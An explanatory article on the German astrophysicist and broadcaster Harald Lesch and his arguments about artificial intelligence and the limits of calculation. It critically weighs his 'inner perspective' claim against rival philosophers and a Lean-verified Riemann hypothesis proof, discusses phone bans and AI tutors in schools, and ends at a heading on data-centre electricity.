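# Harald Lesch on artificial intelligence and the limits of computation

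## Who Harald Lesch is and where he speaks about AI

Harald Lesch (born 1960) is a German astrophysicist, natural philosopher and television presenter. He is professor of theoretical astrophysics at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich (LMU), and since 2008 he has presented science programmes on ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters. He also comments on artificial intelligence (AI) and on digitalisation, the move of work, schooling, administration and social life onto computers and networks. Broadly, he holds that human life and judgement involve more than calculation.

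AI is a side subject for Lesch. In November 2024 he told UBTaktuell, the University of Bayreuth's magazine, that for over a decade he had talked about almost nothing except climate research and the energy transition. His views on AI are therefore scattered across books, interviews and television programmes, most of which other people helped produce.

### Training and academic posts

Lesch studied physics in Giessen and Bonn from 1979 to 1984, according to the CV published by Hochschule für Philosophie München, the Jesuit-run Munich School of Philosophy. He took his doctorate at Bonn in 1987 with a thesis on nonlinear plasma processes in active galactic nuclei. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have lost some or all of their electrons, and an active galactic nucleus is the very bright core of a galaxy, where matter falls towards a massive black hole. He then worked at the state observatory in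 Heidelberg and, from 1991 to 1995, at the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Bonn. He also spent time in Toronto in 1992. He completed his habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, in 1994 and took up the chair at LMU in 1995.

He has taught at the Munich School of Philosophy since 2002. The CV lists him as professor of philosophy of science there. A press release, Hochschule für Philosophie München's *Einladung* (2025), more precisely describes him as a "Lehrbeauftragter", someone who teaches on contract alongside a main post elsewhere. He teaches natural philosophy and the boundary questions of physics. Natural philosophy asks what the findings of science imply about nature as a whole and the place of human beings in it, and he talks about AI from roughly that position.

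Lesch has no evident research record in AI itself. His LMU staff page, *Prof. Dr. Harald Lesch*, lists his areas as plasma astrophysics, public relations and the Wendelstein Observatory, and his CV from the philosophy school mentions no work on AI either. The closest thing to it appears in Eimer's (2021) portrait of him for DUZ, a German magazine about universities. In it, Lesch named several projects he still wanted to take on, including the ethics of digitalisation, the capacity of algorithms to judge, instability in financial markets and how galaxies drive their winds.

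Lesch's career gives him considerable authority on prediction. He wrote a thesis on nonlinear processes, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes and a small difference at the start can grow into a large one, so he knows from his own work that exact laws don't guarantee a useful forecast. On what happens inside an AI system, or what such systems will be able to do in a few years, he is a well-read outsider with unusually good access to specialists. He may still be right on those matters, but his professorship is no evidence that he is, so his arguments about them have to be judged on their merits.

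### From "Leschs Kosmos" to "Terra X Harald Lesch"

Lesch worked for Bayern alpha, the educational channel of the Bavarian public broadcaster, from 1998 to 2007, according to Münchner Kammerspiele's *Portrait of Harald Lesch*. In September 2008 he took over ZDF's television science magazine "Abenteuer Forschung" ("Adventure Research"), which ZDF renamed "Leschs Kosmos" in 2014. A 2018 ZDF brochure describes a monthly programme, shown late on Tuesday evenings, on one topic per edition. By then more than a hundred editions had aired. One dealt with "the new revolution" and the world of tomorrow, and raised the question of whether people would keep control of their own health data.

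Since 2009 he has also presented "Faszination Universum", two films a year about the cosmos within "Terra X", ZDF's long-running documentary brand. They aired on Sundays at 19.30, a much better slot. Lesch compared them to a large essay for the arts pages and said that "Leschs Kosmos" went deeper.

The online channel "Terra X Lesch & Co" started on YouTube in 2016. In 2018 it published a video of five to ten minutes every Wednesday, filmed in a basement room of ZDF's Munich studio. It had more than 330,000 subscribers that year, and about two thirds of its users were between 18 and 34. This age profile suggests that Lesch reaches people whom a programme at 10:45 p.m. mostly misses. When UBTaktuell asked him about TikTok, he said he stayed out of it completely and relied on an editorial team to give him a filtered account of which kinds of video were popular.

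*„Lesch sieht Schwartz“* (Weber and Lesch, 2022) is a newspaper interview he gave in June 2022 about a new ZDF programme of the same name. "Leschs Kosmos" was still running in October 2023, when MIRMI (2023), the robotics and machine intelligence institute of the Technical University of Munich, announced an episode on Germany's ageing population. Its guests were a researcher with a nursing robot called GARMI, a surgeon who performed a remote ultrasound examination, and a professor who showed a model factory run with AI.

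The present series, "Terra X Harald Lesch", began on 21 May 2024, according to TheTVDB's *Terra X Harald Lesch* (2024), an entry in a user-edited database. The entry lists eight regular episodes for that year and thirteen for 2025, each about 28 minutes long. The broadcaster's own page, ZDF's *Terra X Harald Lesch*, lists artificial intelligence first among the themes, before climate change and new kinds of medicine, and says that Lesch will leave the studio for "real life". The series also covers many other subjects, and the filmed conversations that ZDF added in 2026 include ones on noise, deaths from heat, the future of forests and the search for dark matter.

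ZDF is still widening his role. In June 2026 he made his first appearance on its channel on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, as the press notice *Live auf ZDF-Twitch* (2026) announced. The broadcaster also scheduled a two-part film about self-optimisation and long life for late November. Its subjects include AI coaching, food supplements and brain-computer interfaces, according to Viply's *Harald Lesch in "Terra X"* (2026).

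Firm figures for Lesch's total audience are hard to find. LMU's *Harald Lesch named an Honorary Citizen of the City of Munich* (2026) credits him with an audience of millions through "Leschs Kosmos" and a second YouTube format, "Urknall, Weltall und das Leben" ("The Big Bang, the Universe and Life"). Eimer also wrote of millions. Neither source breaks the number down by programme, so neither shows how many people have heard him on AI.

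In 2005 the German Research Foundation gave Lesch its Communicator Award. He won the Bavarian Television Award in 2012 and the German Television Award for infotainment in 2018 and 2020, the second time for "Leschs Kosmos". He received the Hanns Joachim Friedrichs Award, a prize for television journalism, in 2019, the Federal Cross of Merit, First Class, in 2023, and the Bavarian Maximilian Order for Science and Art in 2024. On 16 April 2026 Munich made him its 68th honorary citizen, one of 19 now living, for his scientific work and his commitment to public education and to protecting the climate and the environment. Nearly all of these honours reward explanation. They are good evidence that people understand and trust him, which matters for his influence on what Germans think about AI, but they are not evidence of whether he is right about it.

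### Books, interviews and programmes

Lesch's views on AI reach the public in three forms, and reading them all the same way would be a mistake.

Books give Lesch the most room to argue, but five of the seven selected books on his CV have a co-author. The most important one for AI is *Unberechenbar* ("Incalculable", 2020), which he wrote with Thomas Schwartz, a Catholic priest who teaches business ethics in Augsburg. The title page also credits Simon Biallowons as a collaborator. Lesch and Schwartz write as "we" nearly throughout and present their case as the joint view of a natural scientist and an economist. The passages on astronomy may be Lesch's and those on markets Schwartz's, but that is a guess. There are exceptions, such as a note dated 12 March 2020 in which Lesch introduces himself by name and describes his own utopia, a country that works because everyone does the right thing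 unprompted. It is safe to assume that Lesch endorses the rest of the argument, though he may not have originated all of it.

Lesch speaks in his own words in interviews. The clearest short statement of his position is in ZDF's *Harald Lesch*, the transcript of a May 2025 interview with a ZDF press officer. The officer asked whether AI could help to answer existential questions, and Lesch said no. He described AI as an algorithm that reaches its decisions purely on statistical grounds, even when people leave it to run by itself. He said existential questions depend on an "Innenperspektive", or inner perspective, which AI lacks. It has no standpoint in time and space from which it has had experiences and has hopes, visions and dreams.

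Lesch's answer took 37 seconds, including a joke in which someone asks an AI whether there is a God and it answers, "There is now." The interview was promoting a series on the soul, fate and extraterrestrial life, and the interviewer didn't follow up. So an interview can show what Lesch believes, but it much less often shows why he believes it or how he would answer a good objection.

The conversation with UBTaktuell has the same strengths and weaknesses. There he explained part of the fear of AI by saying that "you simply have no idea what is going on in these boxes". He argued that people always knew what earlier machines were doing, whereas the inside of these machines keeps changing because the software changes. He recalled asking a representative of Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, whether it covers the Monday morning or the Thursday afternoon version of an AI process.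 The question makes the risk easy to grasp, but it treats opacity and change as one problem, although a system can have either without the other. Perhaps he would separate them if he had a whole chapter to discuss them.

Programmes reach the most people but are the weakest evidence of what Lesch himself thinks. For a March 2026 episode about fear, the production company's page, ndF's *Terra X* (2026), credits Annette von Donop and Sophie Allain with direction and screenplay and lists Lesch under "Cast". He told UBTaktuell that the monthly programmes take him two or three days, after the editorial team has prepared the topic with him, and that more would be impossible beside a full-time professorship. The large "Terra X" productions are often finished years before ZDF shows them, a delay that could harm a film about AI much more than one about galaxies. In the 2018 brochure he told ZDF that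 the result astonished him every time. He also admitted that the editors sometimes propose topics he knows nothing about, and that he resists those at first.

He also explained there that he has thought through much of what he presents on television beforehand, sometimes over a whole semester of lectures. So he is more than an actor reading out other people's lines, but viewers can't tell which sentences come from his lectures and which from the script.

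Claims by Lesch's guests can also be mistaken for his own. In August 2026, the Munich newspaper Abendzeitung ran *Harald Lesch fragt nach KI-Gefahren* (Oferath, 2026), an article on a programme about convincing AI fakes. Lesch asks about the dangers, and his guest, the AI expert Katja Muñoz, answers with four errors of thinking that leave people open to manipulation. She calls them the four horsemen of the apocalypse. A headline that pairs his name with her phrase makes it easy to remember the claim as his.

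A cautious rule is to attribute a claim from a programme to Lesch only if he also makes it in an interview or a book, and otherwise to attribute it to the guest or the production. This rule will sometimes miss views he holds. Even then, the programme shows what he is willing to present under his own name and what his audience hears.

### What the main terms mean

Lesch's case centres on the German word "Berechenbarkeit", or calculability. The word covers three ideas that have separate words in English, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

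Something is predictable if people can work out its future states with useful accuracy. Eclipses, for example, are predictable centuries ahead. Lesch and Schwartz have this sense in mind when they call the mechanics of the heavens a paradise for people who calculate ahead.

Something is computable if a machine that follows a step-by-step procedure can produce the answer. Being computable does not make something predictable. A computer can carry out every step of a weather simulation, but the forecast loses nearly all its value after a couple of weeks because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow. Some questions are not computable at all. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

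Being expressible in numbers is the weakest of the three ideas. A teacher can score an essay and a bank can score a customer, but the score doesn't make the pupil or the customer predictable, and it may leave out most of what matters about them. Lesch and Schwartz address this idea when they complain about "Excelisierung", or Excelisation, the treatment of human life as entries in a spreadsheet.

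A language model is a program that continues text. Developers split a huge amount of writing into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and train the program to predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the correct pieces more probable. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and Lesch's remark about boxes is right to that extent. His description of AI as statistical also fits, at least for the last step, where the model uses probabilities to select the next word. But it doesn't explain what the model has to compute internally to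 get those probabilities right, which is a large part of the dispute about machine judgement.

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video; ChatGPT is the best-known example. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human beings in nearly all intellectual abilities. This definition concerns only ability, so a system without any inner perspective in Lesch's sense could still meet it.

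## The argument that life and judgement cannot be calculated

Lesch makes two arguments about what can't be calculated. He and Schwartz developed one about society in *Unberechenbar*, and he gave a much shorter one about AI in the May 2025 interview with ZDF. The arguments sound alike but start from different premises, so the interview isn't a summary of the book. The argument about society has little to do with machines.

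### The case in *Unberechenbar*

The book began in mid-March 2020 in a hotel lobby in Weimar, where Lesch and Schwartz were trying out provocative claims on each other. As the pandemic spread, relatives, colleagues, ZDF and the University of Augsburg kept calling, and eventually one of the two blurted out that he hadn't reckoned with this. The German verb, "rechnen", means both to calculate and to expect. Lesch and Schwartz remark that they work with equations, forecasts and balance sheets every day, but that neither would have arrived at these events by calculation. They kept their original subject but first took up the question of what kind of society people would want to live in when a crisis hits. Herder published the book later that year, and Goldmann brought out a paperback in August 2022.

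Lesch and Schwartz start with the sky, where prediction works perfectly, and ask whether it works as well on Earth. They think it doesn't, because the conditions change even though the same laws of nature still apply to people. A small change causes a larger one, which creates new conditions and new options, so something new can happen. From this they conclude that unpredictability means freedom and variety. They then ask what happens when people apply mathematical equations to living together, or turn physical laws into rules of conduct. They regard both as a misunderstanding of natural science and criticise them alongside "Excelisation", which they leave to the last few of their 176 pages, under a heading that also mentions "liberating card games".

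Their model of a good society is the Bavarian beer garden, which they contrast with a carousel on which everyone shouts for more speed. Guests have to buy their drinks, but a state ordinance of 20 April 1999 lets them bring whatever food they like, whether meat loaf or hummus. As in physics, the rules are fixed, but what happens under them is still open.

Lesch still sees a need for calculation. In his note of 12 March 2020, he wants a society that takes risks but also calculates them. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, which issued its own edition of Lesch and Schwartz's book in 2021, lists among their complaints that people widely ignore the physical laws of the climate. Climate warnings are forecasts derived from equations, so the book's thesis must be narrower than its title suggests. Some things about the shared future can be calculated, and people should act on them, but it is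 a mistake to assume that everything else can be calculated too, or doesn't count. Lesch and Schwartz close their opening chapter with a line from Goethe's *Faust* about people who think that whatever they don't calculate isn't true. They credit Goethe with the wisdom, but in the play Mephistopheles says the line while preparing an emperor to accept a dubious money scheme.

The contrast between predicting the planets and predicting society is also less sharp than they suggest. Small errors in the known positions of the planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years, so nobody can say where the Earth will be on its orbit a hundred million years from now. Society is harder to predict, partly because people, unlike planets, react to forecasts. A prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

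Neither the opening chapters nor any of the chapter titles mention AI, although some chapters deal with speed, technology and limits. The book came out two years before ChatGPT. Readers have to work out for themselves whether its argument is relevant to machine judgement.

### A simple rule with an unpredictable result

The following example is not from Lesch or Schwartz. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) takes a number x between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 − x, and multiplies the result by 4. The answer becomes the new x, and the process repeats. Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second gives 0.9216. A second run uses the same rule but starts from 0.2001.

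| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.101 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 | 0.247 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.743 |

The two paths are almost the same for the first few steps, but by the thirteenth, one is close to zero and the other is near three quarters. While the gap is small, it roughly doubles with each step on average, so forecasting ten more steps would require knowing the starting value about a thousand times more precisely. Lesch and Schwartz describe this physics correctly. The law never changes, but a tiny change in the conditions grows until the outcome is completely different.

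Unpredictability limits people as well as machines, so it isn't an argument against machines in particular. A pocket calculator can compute every step of the rule. The forecast fails because nobody knows the starting value exactly, and a human forecaster fails for the same reason at about the same step. A doctor or judge who has to decide without knowing how things will turn out is in the same position as a program that has to do so, and which of them decides better is still an open question.

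The step from unpredictability to freedom is also weak. The rule above is unpredictable, but nobody would call it free. A friend who is certain to return a lost wallet seems no less free because we can predict it. On a more charitable reading, unpredictability leaves room for freedom because a society would be easier to control if someone could work out its future. That is a reasonable political point about who holds power over whom, but it doesn't show that human judgement contains something no procedure could reproduce.

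Another feature of the example matters for what Lesch says about AI: the overall pattern is predictable even though a single path can't be forecast far ahead. For almost every starting value, about a third of the results will in the long run fall below 0.25 and about a third above 0.75. Climate scientists rely on the same difference when they project average temperatures for decades in which they can't predict a single day's weather. Statistics is therefore often the best tool available when exact prediction fails, and calling a judgement statistical doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with it.

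### The argument from the inner perspective

Lesch's argument in the ZDF interview doesn't depend on predictability at all. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

1. AI judges purely by statistics.
2. AI has no inner perspective, and so no experiences or hopes of its own.
3. Existential questions depend on an inner perspective.
4. So AI can't help people to answer them.

Lesch doesn't say whether the second premise is supposed to follow from the first. If it is, the argument has a gap, because a complete description of a brain in terms of electrical signals and chemical concentrations wouldn't include hopes either, yet brains have them. Lesch can hardly object to the comparison, since later in the same interview he jokingly calls the brain our "CPU" and explains our eyes and ears as products of evolution under natural laws. If natural processes gave human beings an inner perspective, then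 physical systems can have one, and he would need to explain why a built system never could.

The second premise may instead stand on its own. It is plausible as a claim about present systems, and many people who work on AI would agree with it, but there is no accepted test for it. A language model will generate moving text about having hopes because its training text is full of people writing about theirs, so its descriptions of itself are poor evidence either way.

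It is also unclear what something needs in order to have an inner perspective. Lesch calls this perspective an "Institution", which is an odd word in German too. Two minutes earlier he had used the same word about the soul, for something that thinks and feels in us and is more than a reaction of the senses. He told the interviewer that the research on this had astonished him, especially a plant that changes the shape of its leaves to suit its neighbours, and he wondered who is actually deciding there. If he is prepared to ask that about a plant, he ought to explain why the matter is closed for a machine. Perhaps he would say that a plant is alive and can die, which would be a better argument than the one about statistics.

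The conclusion is the weakest part. The interviewer had asked whether AI could *help* with existential questions, and many things without an inner perspective, such as books, do that. ZDF's own introduction to the interview lists "Are we alone in the universe?" among humanity's basic questions, and Lesch knows well how much telescopes and the software that sifts their data contribute to that one. He had also just said that nobody can answer the big questions once and for all. His premises therefore support the more modest claim that AI can't settle an existential question on a person's behalf. That may well be true, and it is compatible with AI being a great help.

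### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

The first premise has become harder to defend since May 2025, at least as most listeners would understand it. "Purely statistical" suggests a system that can only blend what people have already written. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis gives, roughly, the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. It dates from 1859, and there was no earlier proof that a model could have copied.

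The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The same day, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts had compiled without an error and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, who is at MIT, ran these checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, but the results come from fixed checking programs that other people wrote.

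A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, not an easier one that looked like it. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

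So a system that picks its next word by probability helped to find what generations of mathematicians had missed. Finding a proof like this takes judgement in an ordinary sense, because someone or something has to choose which approach to pursue and which to drop. Turing's limit on computation also means that no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but this proof was still found. Lesch never told ZDF that AI would fail at mathematics, so the proof doesn't contradict him directly. But it does refute the low expectation that his description invites, and without that expectation the first premise gives his argument little support.

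The proof does not affect Lesch's point about the inner perspective, because a proof is correct whoever finds it and whatever they feel about it. Mathematics also suits machines about as well as any subject can, since the question is exact and a computer can check the answer. Nobody can write a program to check an answer to whether to have a child, or how to live after a death. Even in mathematics people still have work to do, as the Lean and Mathlib communities are looking forward to explanations of the new ideas in the proof. Alpöge was describing what the result meant to him when he wrote that it could feel like "a loss of a principal guiding light", and Lesch could fairly say that he had this kind of meaning in mind.

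### Can a machine improve moral judgement?

Moral judgement lies between a theorem and an existential question, and German-speaking thinkers disagree sharply about it. Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, believes that people can and should build AI that makes them morally better. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) printed an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence") in January. He argues that ethics begins when people learn to express their feelings, because only then can they tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. They express feelings mainly in language. A couple's row about who takes out the rubbish, he says, is never only about the rubbish. People have put all this language into AI systems, which can therefore find patterns in us that we don't notice and show them to us.

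Gabriel responds to a claim almost identical to Lesch's first premise, but his named opponent is the philosopher Ned Block, who had called language models "autocomplete functions on steroids". He replies that the patterns in the text carry people's thoughts, errors and feelings with them. On the inner perspective, he concedes that AI has no part in touch, glances and bodily feeling, and claims only that it can simulate the mirroring between people. This is enough for him because he wants AI to be a mirror and doesn't need it to be a companion. Lüber (2026) quotes Gabriel's forecast of a "dialogical atmospheric machine" that constantly reflects, corrects and expands us in *Does the world even exist?*, a profile of Gabriel.

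Gabriel is overconfident about some of this. He writes that AI models "know" us better than all psychotherapists, pastors and social scientists put together, but offers no measurement to support it. Reading feelings also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since con men can do it too. Gabriel partly concedes this when he notes that chatbots always nudge users to keep talking, and that AI doesn't automatically contribute to the good. He proposes building ethics into the business model, which makes the moral benefit depend on the companies. Still, he doesn't need to show that AI has an inner life, and if he is even partly right, Lesch is wrong to conclude that AI can't help.

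Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroinformatics researcher, is much closer to Lesch about present systems. In a September 2026 interview with the secular German news service hpd, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“* ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), he says that today's AI lacks abstraction, which he describes as relating the endless variety of sensory input to a few general patterns, as a child does when seeing at once that a stick drawing is Grandma. Language models, he argues, can't make contact with the natural world by themselves or apply ethical principles stated in the abstract. He considers their lack of fixed goals a worse failing. He defines intelligence as the successful pursuit of such goals in changing situations, and by that standard a squirrel does better than a language model.

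After the Riemann proof, it is hard to maintain that these systems are bad at abstraction in general. Von der Malsburg's point about goals and contact with the world is less affected, since a proof requires no such contact. But he doesn't think the limit is permanent. He thinks an AI modelled on nature could be "born" with simple goals and mature through play, physical contact with its surroundings and human example. He would prefer people to keep such a machine on a short lead, without a will to survive or a claim to power, much as they keep dogs and horses. Lesch and von der Malsburg may agree about every system now in use but disagree about what AI could become.

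Lesch's best reply is to give up the word "help" and grant Gabriel that AI may advise people well, even better than most friends would. He could then insist that making a moral judgement involves more than producing the right answer, because someone has to take responsibility for the judgement and live with it. Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher in Klagenfurt, holds a similar view. Wiener Online's *Andrej Zwitter KI Ethik* (2026) summarises his thesis as the claim that ethics grows out of the body and its vulnerability, so nobody can program morality into a machine. Angehrn (2026), in *Das unersetzbare Selbst* ("The Irreplaceable Self"), similarly argues that no technical device can replace human beings in what they experience and do.

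Suppose a woman has to decide whether doctors should keep her father on a ventilator. An AI may estimate his chances more accurately than the doctors can. It may also work out from his letters what he would have wanted, and recommend the choice she will still think right in ten years. But she has to make the decision and live with it. A doctor doesn't have to live with it either, so this point partly applies to human advisers too. But the doctor has to answer for bad advice and may also have lost a father, and many people want advice from someone like that for reasons other than accuracy.

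The Riemann proof does not refute this version of the argument, and neither would much better machines. But the argument is no longer about calculation. It rests on who can be hurt and who is responsible, whether or not the adviser works by statistics. It also depends on machines staying roughly as they are. If engineers ever build what von der Malsburg describes, a machine with a body in one place, a past of its own and goals it can fail to reach, it will have the standpoint in time and space that Lesch asks for. Nobody yet knows how to find out whether it would also have hopes and dreams.

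## Digitalisation, energy use and public control of technology

Lesch's doubts about calculation also shape what he wants society to do with its machines. Most of his proposals concern how people should live, and very few could become law as they stand. The clearest exception is his proposal on mobile phones in primary schools.

### Slowness, reserves and limits

Early in *Unberechenbar*, Lesch and Schwartz say they will question "our sprawling technology mania" ("Technikwahn"), along with turbo-capitalism and the habit of valuing people only for how well they function, which Charlie Chaplin caricatured in *Modern Times*. They therefore seem to object mainly to an economy that treats people as machine parts, and only secondarily to the machines. They also promise concrete solutions.

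The chapter on speed refers to two Franklins. The one guilty of an "original sin" is presumably Benjamin Franklin, who advised a young tradesman that time is money. The other is John Franklin, the British polar explorer and hero of Sten Nadolny's 1983 novel *The Discovery of Slowness*, in which a boy too slow to catch a ball grows up to be a thorough and respected captain. The headings move from the beauty of speed and the "mechanisation of the world" to "rituals of slowness". A family can adopt a ritual, such as a meal without phones, but a transport ministry or a software company can't do much with the idea. Slowness is also harder on some people than others, such as a patient whose scan takes three weeks to get from one clinic to another.

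The chapter on reserves is more practical. Lesch and Schwartz object to what they call a "Streckengeschäft" mentality, after the practice in which a dealer keeps no stock and goods go directly from the manufacturer to the customer. They call the end of the larder a big problem, and Germany was running short of protective masks when they began the book. A government can require hospitals to hold a set number of weeks' supplies. The same idea applies to software, since a hospital that keeps paper forms, and staff who know how to fill them in, can go on admitting patients when its network fails. But reserves cost money every year and are rarely needed, so a firm that keeps them looks inefficient next to one that doesn't. Good attitudes are unlikely to survive that pressure for long, which is a reason to require reserves by law.

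Lesch and Schwartz argue in "In praise of limits" that people should protect the planet's limits and courageously acknowledge limits and taboos. Protecting the planet's limits can mean capping emissions at a set level by a set date. But people can't act on the call for taboos until someone specifies which technologies are taboo, and none of the chapter's headings names one.

Lesch's note of March 2020 has the same weakness. His ideal society stays calm in a crisis, looks at the facts and is brave enough to take entirely new steps. These are traits of temperament, and a society in which everyone did the right thing unprompted would not need regulators. His utopia is therefore little help in deciding what regulators should do when people behave differently.

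### Phones and paper in schools

Lesch comes closest to a digital policy when he talks about schools. In *Gute Bildung sieht anders aus* ("Good Education Looks Different"), he and Klaus Zierer, professor of school education at the University of Augsburg, call for a revolution in the German education system (Lesch and Zierer, 2024). They say at the start that classes have never been so small, and schools have never had so many staff or so much money, yet results in reading, writing, arithmetic and science are falling. They argue that the pandemic can't fully explain the decline because it has gone on for more than ten years. The opening pages give no test scores and leave the evidence to the endnotes.

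They also reject extra German and mathematics lessons, which an advisory commission to the state education ministers had recommended, as more of the same. Like the British educationist Ken Robinson, they believe that misguided standardisation kills children's creativity, and that schools teach children to avoid mistakes although nobody learns without making them. They suggest that this "pedagogical climate crisis" may be almost more serious than the ecological one.

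The attack on measurement connects the two books. diagnose-funk (2025), a group that campaigns against mobile-phone radiation, quotes Lesch and Zierer's praise for a humanist tradition that "does not rely on measurability" and treats education as free from purpose. Yet Lesch and Zierer know largely from researchers' measurements that pupils are doing worse. They could reply that a test is a good way to check on a school system but a bad basis for a lesson. That would be sensible, but they would then be objecting only to a particular use of measurement.

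None of the seven main chapters has devices or AI in its title, and the introduction mentions neither. Lesch and Zierer were more specific on television, in a 45-minute appearance on "Das Rote Sofa", a programme of the regional public broadcaster NDR, on 5 February 2025. Schewe (2025) mentions the appearance in *Rezension von Lesch, H. & Zierer, K. (2024). Gute Bildung sieht anders aus*. The presenter put to them the slogan that nobody needs the "Digitalpakt", the federal and state programme that funds school technology, and that schools need a pact for pencil and paper instead. According to diagnose-funk, both concluded that Germany needs a ban on mobile phones at least to the end of primary school, because phones destroy concentration and hinder social contact.

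Diagnose-funk's account calls for some caution because diagnose-funk is an interested party and is paraphrasing. It also presents the statement that school can make children ill as Lesch and Zierer's own view, although in the book they attribute it to some school psychologists. Still, a phone ban is a concrete demand that specifies a device, a place and an age. In most German states, primary school ends when children are about ten.

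The demand is no longer radical either. According to UNESCO figures cited by diagnose-funk, 79 education systems (40%) had banned smartphones in schools by the end of 2024, up from 60 a year earlier. Saxony has banned phones in primary schools since 1 February 2026, and the federal education minister, Karin Prien, says private phone use has no place there. In American schools, a first wave of bans on pagers and early mobile phones began in the late 1980s, according to Forum Bildung Digitalisierung's *Smartphone-Nutzung an Schulen* (2025).

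It is less clear that bans help pupils learn. An expert told a hearing on 8 May 2025 that bans reduce phone use in lessons but not outside school, and improve neither results nor mental well-being, according to minutes published by the parliament of a north-eastern German state (Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2025). The expert compared bans to medicine that only brings down a fever. The reading list of a German podcast, *Stefan und Madlen diskutieren ein Handyverbot an Schulen*, includes two studies of how bans affect exam results. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy compared results in English schools before and after bans and found gains, mainly among weaker pupils, while Dany Kessel and colleagues found none in a similar study in Sweden. Both studies looked at teenagers, so they offer little evidence about a ban for children under ten. Exam results also don't measure whether children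 talk to each other at break, if that is the aim of a ban.

Zierer has gone further without Lesch. Universität Augsburg's *Planvolle Digitalisierung statt digitaler Planlosigkeit* (2025) describes *Das Digital-Dilemma*, a book he wrote with the generation researcher Rüdiger Maas and the psychologist Christian Montag. After analysing several hundred studies, they call for a phone ban in the lower and middle years of secondary school. They oppose giving every pupil a tablet and prefer school-owned devices that are handed out for particular lessons. Lesch may agree with these proposals, but he did not co-write the book.

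### What AI does for pupils

Schools that ban phones still have to decide what to do about AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule* (Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a research review for the federal education ministry, distinguishes general chatbots from intelligent tutoring systems. A tutoring system covers one subject. It sets an exercise, uses the answer to identify what the pupil hasn't understood, and chooses a hint or the next exercise accordingly.

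The evidence for such tutors is fairly strong. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that pupils learn more with them than from whole-class teaching or a textbook alone, and about as much as in small groups or one-to-one with a teacher. The tutors work better alongside ordinary lessons than in place of them. One meta-analysis of AI tools more broadly, with almost 3,000 learners, found a large effect on achievement, strongest in secondary schools and weakest in primary schools. Evidence on generative AI was still limited in May 2025. Older kinds of chatbot had medium to large effects, but these faded as the novelty wore off.

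Scheiter and colleagues also warn of "deskilling", meaning that pupils who regularly hand their exercises to a chatbot may lose the skills they are meant to practise, or never acquire them. This supports Lesch and Zierer's point about mistakes, because a pupil who has ChatGPT write her essay makes no mistakes of her own to correct.

Tutoring systems are more awkward for Lesch and Zierer. Suppose two boys get the same sum wrong, one because he forgot to carry the ten and the other because he has never understood what the tens column means. A good tutoring program gives them different exercises next, which a teacher with 25 children often can't manage. This is the individual attention that Lesch and Zierer find lacking in standardised schooling. But the program can provide it only by recording every answer and keeping a running numerical estimate of what each child can do. That looks a lot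 like Excelisation, so anyone who opposes both standardisation and measurement has to decide which is worse.

Their suspicion is better founded when a machine does the grading. In one study that Scheiter and colleagues describe, the language model GPT-4 graded the same student answers ten times. It gave the same grade in 69% of cases, but its grade matched the teachers' in only 26% and was two grades away in another 24%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may do much better. Teachers' grades are also an imperfect standard. Other studies in the review found that a pupil's earlier marks can sway teachers' judgement, and that teachers expect different results from children of different ethnic and social backgrounds.

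The best argument for moving faster is that many pupils will use AI at home whatever their schools do. In a representative survey of Germans aged 14 to 20 that Scheiter and colleagues cite, only 7% of pupils reported a general ban on AI at their school. But 38% said AI played no role there, and another 38% said there were no uniform rules and everything depended on the teacher. Pupils whose parents can't afford a version with proper data protection will use a free one and give up their data in return. A pact for pencil and paper can't keep AI out of children's lives, and it may leave poorer children to work out how to use it without help.

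The two sides nearly agree about young children. Scheiter and colleagues say that AI can't offer human warmth or replace building things and doing experiments, and that it should only supplement teaching in primary schools. The disagreement is mainly about teenagers, for whom the review gives good reasons to use specialised tutors under a teacher's guidance but far fewer to simply hand out chatbots.

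### Electricity for data centres and AI

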